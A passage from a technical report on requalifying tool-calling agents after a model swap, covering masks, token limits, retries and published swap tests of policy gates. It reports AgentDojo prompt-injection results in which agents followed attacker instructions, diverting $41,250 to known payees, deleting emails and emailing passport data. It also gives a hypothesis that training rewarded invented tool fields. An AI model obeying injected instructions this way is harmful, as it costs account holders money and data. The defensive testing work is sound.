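OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning, one way to train a new model to behave like the old one. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs, and fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires their base models. A shop that had fine-tuned a model to write its refund format would need another way to get that format from the replacement.

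### Masks and token limits

The set of valid refund calls is defined in characters, so it stays the same when the model is replaced. The masks change because they list tokens from one model's vocabulary. On the shop's own servers, using an old mask with the new model will usually cause an error, because the two vocabularies differ in size and the software can't match the mask to the new one. If the sizes match, the same token number may stand for a comma in one vocabulary and a syllable in the other, and the mask will allow and forbid more or less arbitrary text without causing an error. A validator would start rejecting calls immediately.

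A vendor rebuilds the masks for its own models, but the customer still has to adjust every token limit. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 turns the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 did. An 800-token answer becomes about 1,040 tokens, so a limit of 1,000 now cuts it off, perhaps in the middle of a call. The request still succeeds, so the application won't notice the truncation unless it checks why the response ended. The price per token is a third lower, but the same text costs only about 13% less.

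Thinking also counts towards the limit. At medium effort and above, Claude Fable 5.2 keeps thinking even when the prompt tells it to answer directly, an instruction that Fable 5.1 usually followed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a request with room only for a short answer can therefore end before the model writes any text.

### Tags, templates and parsers

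Each model family has its own way of marking a tool call. A chat template lays out the conversation and tool definitions in the format used in the model's training, and a parser finds the call in the reply. Ronacher (2026) compares two formats in *Better Models*. He infers from markers leaked into public text that Claude models write simple arguments directly between XML-like tags and put lists of objects there as JSON. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use a published format in which a marker indicates that JSON follows, so the serving software can start masking at that point.

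A parser for one of these formats would not find a call written in the other. The server would log a success, and the customer would see stray markup instead of a refund. According to Ronacher, who read Claude Code's compressed source code, it searches the model's visible text for leaked call markup and prompts the model again when it finds some. The shop could run the same search to count leaks.

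A wrong template is harder to notice because the model still answers, but less well. This happened to the smallest model in Lee's tests when it was run without its chat format.

Existing code can mishandle even a correct call from a new model. Anthropic warns that newer models may escape characters in tool arguments differently. A standard JSON parser recovers the same value either way, but a fraud filter that searches the raw text for "José" could miss the name without raising an error.

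### Settings that the new model rejects

A new model may drop a feature that earlier ones supported, as happened with prefilling, in which the developer writes the first characters of the model's reply. If the developer supplies an opening brace, the model will most likely continue in JSON. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended the technique for enforcing formats, but Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards reject prefilled requests with a 400 (bad request) error. One replacement Anthropic suggests is structured outputs, which enforces a schema, whereas prefilling only encouraged the model to follow one.

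Testing a setup with only a greeting can miss errors that appear later in a session or only during certain tasks. In a bug report on Google's developer forum, a user of Antigravity, a Google programming tool, describes Claude sessions that ran normally for several turns and then failed with the prefill error. The user suspected that the tool had begun ending the message history with an assistant message. In another report on the forum, ordinary chat worked but every attempt to create a file failed.

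Anthropic also dropped forced tool choice, a setting that makes the model call a tool, in September 2026. Claude Fable 5 accepts the setting, but Fable 5.1 returns an error. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that the model always thinks first, and that a forced call would skip this step and move the reasoning into the tool's arguments, making them worse. Developers should instead name the tool in the prompt and turn on strict mode. The form of a call is then still guaranteed, but the call itself is not. Anthropic says the model follows such instructions reliably, but the shop would have to measure how often it does.

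The shop's developers could search their code for Anthropic's setting and find nothing, because software between the shop and the vendor can add it. LiteLLM, a gateway that translates requests between vendors' formats, converts OpenAI's "required" tool choice into the Anthropic setting that Fable 5.1 rejects.

Replacing a model can also remove schema enforcement, even when both models come from the same vendor. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys can use strict mode with Claude Opus 5.5 but not with Fable 5.2, where Anthropic tells them to remove the setting and validate the output themselves. Without strict mode, a malformed call arrives as an ordinary successful response. Where strict mode is available, Anthropic limits how complex a tool definition can be. Ronacher notes that requests over the limit fail, so this problem is at least easy to notice.

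Another change breaks the retry technique described earlier, in which the application deletes a rejected order number from the schema before asking again. With Fable 5.2, the API returns an error if the application changes the tools mid-conversation and then sends the model's earlier reasoning back. Repeating the request doesn't help, so a loop that treats this error like a failed validation will use up its attempts. The shop would have to announce the change in a new system message at the end of the conversation.

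### Changes that raise no error

The table lists further differences that don't cause requests to fail. The one about parallel calls comes from OpenRouter, a service that offers many vendors' models through one interface, and the others come from Anthropic's guide.

| Move | What changes | What the shop might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | The default effort rises from medium to high | Different costs, delays and results |
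| Opus 5 to Fable 5.2 | Comments between tool calls arrive as thinking, not text | A progress display that goes blank |
| Opus 5 to Fable 5.2 | Safety classifiers cover more categories | More refusals |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | The model may make fewer independent calls per turn | Long tasks that take more turns |
| Fable 5.2 back to Opus 5.5 | The API drops reasoning that Opus cannot read | A slower, costlier first turn |

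The last row matters for automatic fallback. When a classifier declines a request, Fable 5.2 can hand it over only to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and neither can read Fable 5.2's reasoning. A team that uses fallback has therefore replaced one model with several and needs to test them all.

### What can be rebuilt and what needs measuring

When the model is replaced, the constrained-decoding engine has to compile the schema for the new model's vocabulary. The guarantee then holds again, because its proof doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. If the new model doesn't support token masking, the validator still prevents malformed calls from running.

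No proof covers the model's choice of tool or argument values, which depend on its training. Its tendency to call a tool when none is needed also depends on training, and in the MetaTool tests it differed even between models of the same family. When the validator checks something the decoder doesn't enforce, validity on the first attempt is not guaranteed either and can only be measured as a rate.

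A newer model can be worse on that measure. Ronacher investigated failures in Pi, a programming agent whose editing tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to these entries, and Pi rejected the calls. None of the older Claude models did this. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. The old and new texts were correct in every failed call that Ronacher inspected. Strict mode removed the problem in his runs.

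He hypothesizes that Anthropic trains its models with Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code's editing tool has a flatter schema, and the program silently discards unknown fields, so a model could add them in training and still be rewarded. If he is right, training could make a model better at programming but worse at following other companies' schemas. One bug in one tool is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it shows that a team can't assume tool calls will stay valid after an upgrade.

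For the shop, suppose that first-pass validity falls from 98% to 85%, that attempts fail independently, and that the limit stays at three.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass validity | 98% | 85% |
| Mean attempts per call | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| Calls still failing after three attempts | 0.001% | 0.34% |
| Failures at 10,000 refunds a day | About one every 12 days | About 34 a day |

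The mean number of attempts rises by only 15%, which a team might attribute to ordinary variation. Final failures rise about 420-fold, because the probability of three failures in a row is the cube of the probability of a single failure.

Raising the limit to six attempts would bring final failures back to about 0.001%, but some customers would wait twice as long. If the verifier is a language model that misses 1% of forbidden calls, the higher limit would also roughly double the chance that one gets through, to about 6%. Extra attempts don't help with requests that always fail, so the shop should look at the errors first. If most are invented fields, strict mode will fix them without retries.

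### A requalification procedure

Anthropic advises developers to re-run their own tests at different effort levels after a migration and to measure cost and latency again. A shop that issues refunds should probably do more than this.

1. Freeze the gate, its policy, the validator, the tool schemas and the retry limit, and record their versions. If the policy changes along with the model, nobody will know which of them caused a worse result. Set the effort level explicitly, so that a new default doesn't change it.

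2. Rebuild the masks, template and parser, and check that they are running. Ask the model to write the refund amount in words. If a call comes back with `"forty"` as the amount, the decoder is not enforcing the schema. Then send a request that plainly needs a tool and confirm that the parser finds the call.

3. Replay recorded tasks on both models, with a simulated payment service so that no money moves. Include long conversations, since a fresh one-line prompt never reproduced Ronacher's failures. Run each task several times, because some new models, Sonnet 5 among them, reject the temperature settings that would make their output less random.

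4. Inject known faults, such as a payment that succeeds but times out, a missing order or a damage claim that another conversation has just paid. The next section describes a study that did this with a briefing agent. Also send a fixed set of forbidden calls directly to the gate, without any model. Its decisions should match those from before the swap exactly, and any difference means that the migration has broken something, perhaps by renaming a tool.

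5. Measure first-pass validity, repairs at the second attempt, abstention, argument accuracy, refusals, utility, cost and delay, each separately. Anthropic's service reports a refusal as a successful response, so ordinary error monitoring won't count it.

6. Compare the results with thresholds that the team wrote down before the replay. If the new model passes, give it a small share of live conversations, and return to the old one if it crosses a threshold there.

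A recorded conversation has no customer reply to a question that the old model never asked, so the shop should score the new model's next call at fixed points in the recordings and use a simulated customer for whole tasks. If an unlinked test account replays conversations that contain Fable 5.2's reasoning, the API drops the reasoning and the request still succeeds. The test conditions then differ from those its customers meet and may be easier, since removing the reasoning from the history halved the failure rate in Ronacher's tests.

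The right thresholds depend on what a mistake costs. For the shop, they might look like this:

| Measure | Roll back if |
|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that reach the payment service | There are any |
| First-pass validity | It is below 95% |
| Abstention accuracy | It falls by more than 2 points |
| Refusals of legitimate requests | They exceed 0.5% |
| Utility | It falls by more than 2 points |

The 95% figure comes from the retry arithmetic, since at that level about one refund a day would fail all three attempts. Checking the 2-point limits requires a large set of recordings. With 200 tasks, a fall from 98% to 85% means about 30 failures instead of 4, which is a clear difference. A fall to 96% means 8 instead of 4, which could easily be chance. With 2,000 tasks, the same fall means 80 failures instead of 40, which is unlikely to be chance.

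During the live trial, the new model should take only new conversations and handle each one to the end, so that a rollback doesn't strip the reasoning from a conversation already under way. The shop should keep the recordings and scores in files it controls, because vendors also retire testing tools. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026. Once the vendor shuts down the old model, the shop can switch back only to another model that has already passed its tests, so it should start testing when the retirement notice arrives.

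## What held and what moved in tests that replaced the model

A few research teams have already run part of this procedure, replacing the model while keeping the surrounding software fixed. Their results mostly fit the theory. Rules enforced in code kept working, while the quality of the model's output changed. But some of the perfect scores were almost inevitable, and some harm occurred without any rule violation.

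### A briefing agent with three models

*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested an agent that writes investment briefings on Korean companies. The agent produces answers, not tool calls, so its results apply to refunds only by analogy. Ordinary code works out which company a question is about, selects facts from a list of 113 approved statements and attaches links to their sources. The model writes up the selected facts in a required structure. A validator checks the answer, and if the answer fails, code produces the briefing from a template instead.

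The researchers put 30 questions to each of three models, three times each.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |
| Passed the code-enforced checks | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |
| Valid at the first attempt | 74 | 89 | 71 | 234 |
| Passed every check | 62 (68.9%) | 77 (85.6%) | 59 (65.6%) | 198 |

The code-enforced checks require a complete internal record, source links, suitable follow-up questions, no internal identifiers in the answer and no advice to buy or sell. The full set also checks the model's part of the work for the output format, the expected facts and the required structure.

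Ahn and Kim found that the models' full pass rates differed by more than chance would explain. For every model, the number of runs that passed every check is exactly 12 below the number valid at the first attempt. Each question was run three times, so the same four questions may have failed with all three models, which would suggest a problem with the questions or their scoring. The models would then have differed only in how often their output was valid at the first attempt.

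### How much of the 270 out of 270 was certain in advance

Three of the code-enforced checks cover the internal record, which code writes, the links, which code attaches, and the follow-up questions, which code builds, so a new model could hardly affect them. The checks for internal identifiers and investment advice examine the model's text, but if the validator finds either, the template replaces the answer before anyone reads it. The perfect score is therefore mainly evidence that the software ran as designed, like the 100% compliance scores in the Agent-C tests.

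Validators that never rejected anything would have produced the same score. To rule this out, Ahn and Kim made seven copies of one valid briefing, each with a single fault, such as a missing fact, the wrong company, a broken link or an internal identifier in the text. The validators caught all seven, and in each case only the check responsible for that fault raised an error. The faults were obvious, though, and none involved investment advice. A check that looks for phrases such as "buy" or "target price" might miss "this looks like a good moment to add to your holding".

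Another experiment kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the model and changed the enforcement. It added ten questions designed to draw out investment advice or internal data, which brought each condition to 120 runs.

| Enforcement | Violations that reached the reader | Answers refused or blocked | Runs counted as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| Validator with the template as a fallback | 0 | 0 | 120 |
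| Separate filter that can redact or refuse | 0 | 32 | 88 |

All 30 violations came from the 30 runs with the added questions. In the 90 runs with ordinary questions, Sonnet broke neither rule even without the validator. The test with three models used only ordinary questions, so the validator probably had little advice or internal data to catch, at least with Sonnet. The experiment with one model is therefore better evidence that the code makes a difference, but Ahn and Kim did not repeat it with the other two models.

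The validator did not reduce utility because the template could always supply an acceptable briefing. Few tool calls have a substitute that complete. The shop can fall back on a menu of orders, but the customer then has to do some of the work.

### Turning a written policy into rules

*NOMOS*, by Yu, Kim and Choi, tests a gate on tool calls. The gate contains no language model, but its compiler uses one to translate a written policy into rules.

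1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It can only choose conditions from a fixed list that code knows how to test, such as "the user has not logged in". The compiler runs this step five times.
3. Code compares each proposed rule with the tools' schemas, and repairs or rejects those that cannot work.
4. Code merges duplicates, keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced, and stores each one with the sentence it came from.

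For most of the tests, the model in step 2 was gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google. It proposed 79 rules for an airline's policy, of which 29 (37%) had structural defects, and 53 for a retailer's, of which 7 (13%) did. A rule with a structural defect named real tools but could not work properly as written.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool and code cannot narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
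| The rule reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system can satisfy the rule's condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |

The model turned the retailer's authentication requirement into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two look-up tools used for authentication, so no retail conversation could have reached a refund. A person reading the policy would assume an exception for those tools, but a gate applies the rule exactly as written. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting the two tools.

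Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained after all the checks. In a separate extraction with every check switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. Faulty rules still appeared when a stronger, frontier model did the extraction. Six of its 91 candidate rules read arguments that their tools lacked, and one of its finished rules would have refused every airline call.

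These checks find rules that cannot work, but they miss working rules that misstate the policy. In a telecom policy, the compiler turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu, Kim and Choi replayed recorded conversations through the rule and found that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully. A clause that the compiler misses is harder to notice. The retail gate cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 30.8% to 6.9%, and about half of the remaining violations fell under two clauses that the compiler had produced no rule for.

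Recompiling a policy with a new model may change the rules, so the requalification procedure should also freeze the compiled rules.

### The same rules with a different agent

Yu, Kim and Choi kept the rules fixed when they replaced gemma-4-26B with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. They ran both models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads, and on the airline tasks from τ²-bench. They counted airline violations with a separate set of 16 hand-written rules, so the count did not rely on the gate's own decisions. Each table cell gives the result without the gate, then with it.

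| | gemma-4-26B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: attack success rate | 46.5% → 0% | 44.1% → 0% |
| Banking: tasks completed with no attack | 79.2% → 70.8% | 37.5% → 35.4% |
| Airline: data-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 86.9% → 7.1% |
| Airline: data-changing calls executed in 250 runs | 353 → 116 | 413 → 28 |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% → 47.6% | 22.8% → 46.8% |

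The banking result is convincing because both agents kept attempting the attacker's call. With the gate in place, they did so in 42.4% and 40.7% of attacked runs, and the gate refused every attempt. If the agents had never attempted the call, no attack would have succeeded either, but the gate would not have been tested.

The 7.1% for Llama is much less certain because it comes from only 28 calls, 2 of which were violations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 23%. Llama also played the customer in its airline tests, so the swap changed both sides of the conversation. The size of the improvement also depends on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for gemma and 80.9% for Llama, while the rates with the gate stay the same.

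With the gate, the two agents completed almost the same share of airline tasks. Yu, Kim and Choi present this as the same rules correcting both models, but much of the similarity may come from how many tasks call for a refusal. The agent should refuse 24 of the 50 airline tasks, as in the PolicyGuard tests, so an agent that never changed a booking might complete up to 48% of them. With the gate, Llama made only 28 changes in 250 runs and completed 46.8%. The gate clearly stopped Llama from doing damage, but the score is weak evidence that Llama could handle the bookings customers were entitled to.

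A check that relied on a model became less effective when that model was replaced. Yu, Kim and Choi built a verifier in the style of PolicyGuard, and with it the agent succeeded in all five trials on 38.0% of airline tasks. When they ran the verifier on a local model instead, this figure fell to 16.0%. With the deterministic gate, it was 32.0%.

### Harmful calls that the rules allowed

The banking policy permits payments to anyone the account holder has named or dealt with before. In 8 of 288 attacked runs (2.8%), gemma responded to the attack by paying someone already in the transaction history. Llama did so in 11 of 140 runs (7.9%). Llama's payments totaled $41,250, including $40,000 in a single task where the user had only asked a question.

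The attack success rate stayed at zero because the attacker received nothing, but the account holder still lost the money. Another rule was supposed to require that the user had asked for the payment, but it counted any payment to a known payee as requested, so it could not catch these cases. Similarly, a shop that allows refunds only to the original payment card stops a thief from receiving the money but does not stop a refund that nobody asked for.

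Similar gaps appeared in AgentDojo's workspace tasks, which involve email, files and calendars. In 9 of 560 attacked runs, Llama deleted some of the user's data on the attacker's orders, including 37 emails. The written policy restricted which emails the assistant could delete, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some kind of change. In a travel task, Llama emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named for another purpose. The policy did not forbid this.

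With a fixed rule set, the remaining harm depends on which permitted calls the model makes. A loose rule can look safe for months because the current model never makes the harmful calls the rule permits, but a new model may make them in its first week. The requalification replay should therefore compare the two models' final account balances and deleted records, as well as the number of refused calls.

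The reported attack rate can also rise without any more malicious calls getting through. On the Slack tasks, the attack rate with the gate was 0% for gemma and 10.5% for Llama, yet the gate blocked every malicious call in the runs that made up the 10.5%. The benchmark scores the attack in those runs by the calls an agent attempts, and Llama kept attempting the rest of the sequence after each refusal.

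### What the rules cost in completed tasks

With no attack present, the gate reduced gemma's completion of ordinary Slack tasks from 19 of 21 (90.5%) to 3 of 21 (14.3%). To stop attacks, the gate lets the agent write only to people, channels and web addresses that the user has named. But much of the legitimate work involves acting on what the agent reads, such as summarising an article a colleague has posted. The gate cannot distinguish a link posted by a colleague from one planted by an attacker.

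The gate lowered gemma's task completion rate by 22.5 percentage points on the workspace tasks, 8.3 on banking and 5.0 on travel. Llama's rate on banking fell by only 2.1 points, but it completed few of those tasks even without the gate. Yu, Kim and Choi report the loss on the other three sets of tasks only for gemma.

With an earlier version of the Slack rules, 57.1% of tasks were completed, but 14.3% of attacks succeeded. One rule checked for an argument named `recipient` in several tools that had no such argument. The rule blocked a call only when it found an unknown recipient, so it never blocked calls to those tools. The repaired rule stopped all the attacks but also blocked most of the legitimate work.

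Changing only the policy can let an agent complete more tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo, using the same GPT-4o agent and the same gate, called FORGE. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under a policy that blocked every consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text, and 62.5% under a policy that checked where each argument had come from. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under either policy. Without FORGE, the agent completed 83.7% of the tasks and 14.1% of attacks succeeded.

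### The same output with enforcement on and off

When a test runs the model again for each condition, some of the difference between conditions comes from random variation in its output. *DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by saving each model's output and scoring it twice, once with enforcement on and once with it off.

Their models turn written requests into automated trades in decentralised finance (DeFi), where software exchanges one currency for another from a shared pool. A large order worsens its own price. If an order equals a share *f* of the pool's holdings of the currency being sold, and the exchange charges a fee of 0.3%, the loss compared with the initial price is

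$$\text{price impact}(f)=1-\frac{0.997}{1+0.997f}$$

An order worth a tenth of the pool loses about 9.3%, and one worth half of it loses 33.5%. Kumar and colleagues counted any trade with an impact above 5% as unsafe. A slippage limit, a common safeguard, doesn't help here because it blocks a trade if the price gets much worse after the quote, and the quote already includes the order's own impact.

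The researchers' enforcement layer adds whatever protections the model left out, including a check that blocks trades with a high price impact. On requests written after they had finalised the method, the saved outputs produced 14 to 17 unsafe trades per version of the system with the layer off and none with it on. This was true for both Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini. But the share of workflows that contained every required step, setting and protection depended on the model. With the layer on and the model writing the whole workflow, it was 64% for Gemini and 48% for GPT.

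Although no unsafe trades had gone through, the layer did not guarantee that none would. It adds an impact limit only if the model has left it out, so it would keep a limit of 50% set by the model. In a stress test of 36 combinations of trade size and limit, two unsafe trades went through. The refund gate that trusted a price supplied by the model had the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues then capped the limit at 3%, which removed the failures in the same 36 cases, but they designed the cap after seeing those failures.

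Simply telling the models to make the workflow safe also produced no unsafe trades on those requests, so the absence of unsafe trades is weak evidence that the code works. A developer can learn more by reading the code or, as Kumar and colleagues did, by feeding it values that the current models rarely write.

All the trades ran on a simplified local exchange, and each model answered each request only once.

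### Tests with stronger models

Most of the models in these swap tests are small or fairly old. The main exception is *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, which tested FORGE with three of the strongest models available in early 2026. The table gives their results on the 50 airline tasks, first without FORGE and then with it.

| Agent | Average success rate | Succeeded in all four trials |
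|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 64% → 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 34% → 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% → 81.0% | 76% → 68% |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest scores without the gate and gained the most from it. Gemini's 8-point decline may be chance, since it amounts to only four tasks. In 117 of the 150 combinations of task and model, the gate blocked nothing in any trial, so any difference there comes from variation between runs. In the other 33, the average success rate rose by 31 points. On 114 retail tasks, the gate changed each model's average success rate by about 3 points or less. These scores measure task success, not violations, so they mainly show that strong models can work within the rules.

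The other evidence on frontier models is thinner. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes an earlier version of FORGE as raising compliance from 48% to 93% across frontier models, with no violations in the runs that used it. If both results are correct, the 93% must measure more than the absence of violations, perhaps also whether the agent finished the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested four hand-written gates on the airline tasks. They improved gpt-4o-mini's success rate, and the gain recurred in a separate set of runs. Nearly all of it came from one rule about which bookings a customer may cancel. The paper calls its results with frontier models only suggestive.

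Some papers describe a system's models as interchangeable without fully testing this. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes a negotiation system designed to work with any model on either side. Its experiments use one model on each side and, according to the paper, test the claim only with a single change of model on one side.

The swap tests of the briefing agent, NOMOS, DeFiFlowBench and FORGE cover ten models in total, with at most three in any one of them. In PHACT's test with two models and Agent-C's with five, enforcement also held while task success varied. Testing so few models matters little when a proof covers every possible model, as Moon and Varshney's does, but it matters a great deal for success rates.

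| Property | When the model changed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of payments to the attacker's account | Held | *NOMOS*: no such payment went through with either agent |
| Internal data and investment advice kept from the reader | Held | Ahn and Kim: 270 runs, ordinary questions only |
| No unsafe trades | Held, but not guaranteed | Kumar and colleagues: none with either model, two in the stress test |
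| First-pass validity | Moved | Ahn and Kim: from 79% to 99% |
| Task success with the gate on | Moved | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*: from 77.5% to 86.0% on airline tasks |
| Payments diverted to known payees | Moved | *NOMOS*: 2.8% and 7.9% |
| Quality of a language-model verifier | Moved | *NOMOS*: from 38.0% to 16.0% of tasks completed in all five trials |
| Questions designed to break the rules, with several models | Not tested | Ahn and Kim used one model |
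| A change of model in the middle of a conversation | Not tested | Each run kept the same agent throughout |
| Masks rebuilt for a new model's vocabulary | Not tested | The swap tests examined checks on finished output |
| The newest flagship models | Not tested | The strongest models tested date from early 2026 or before |
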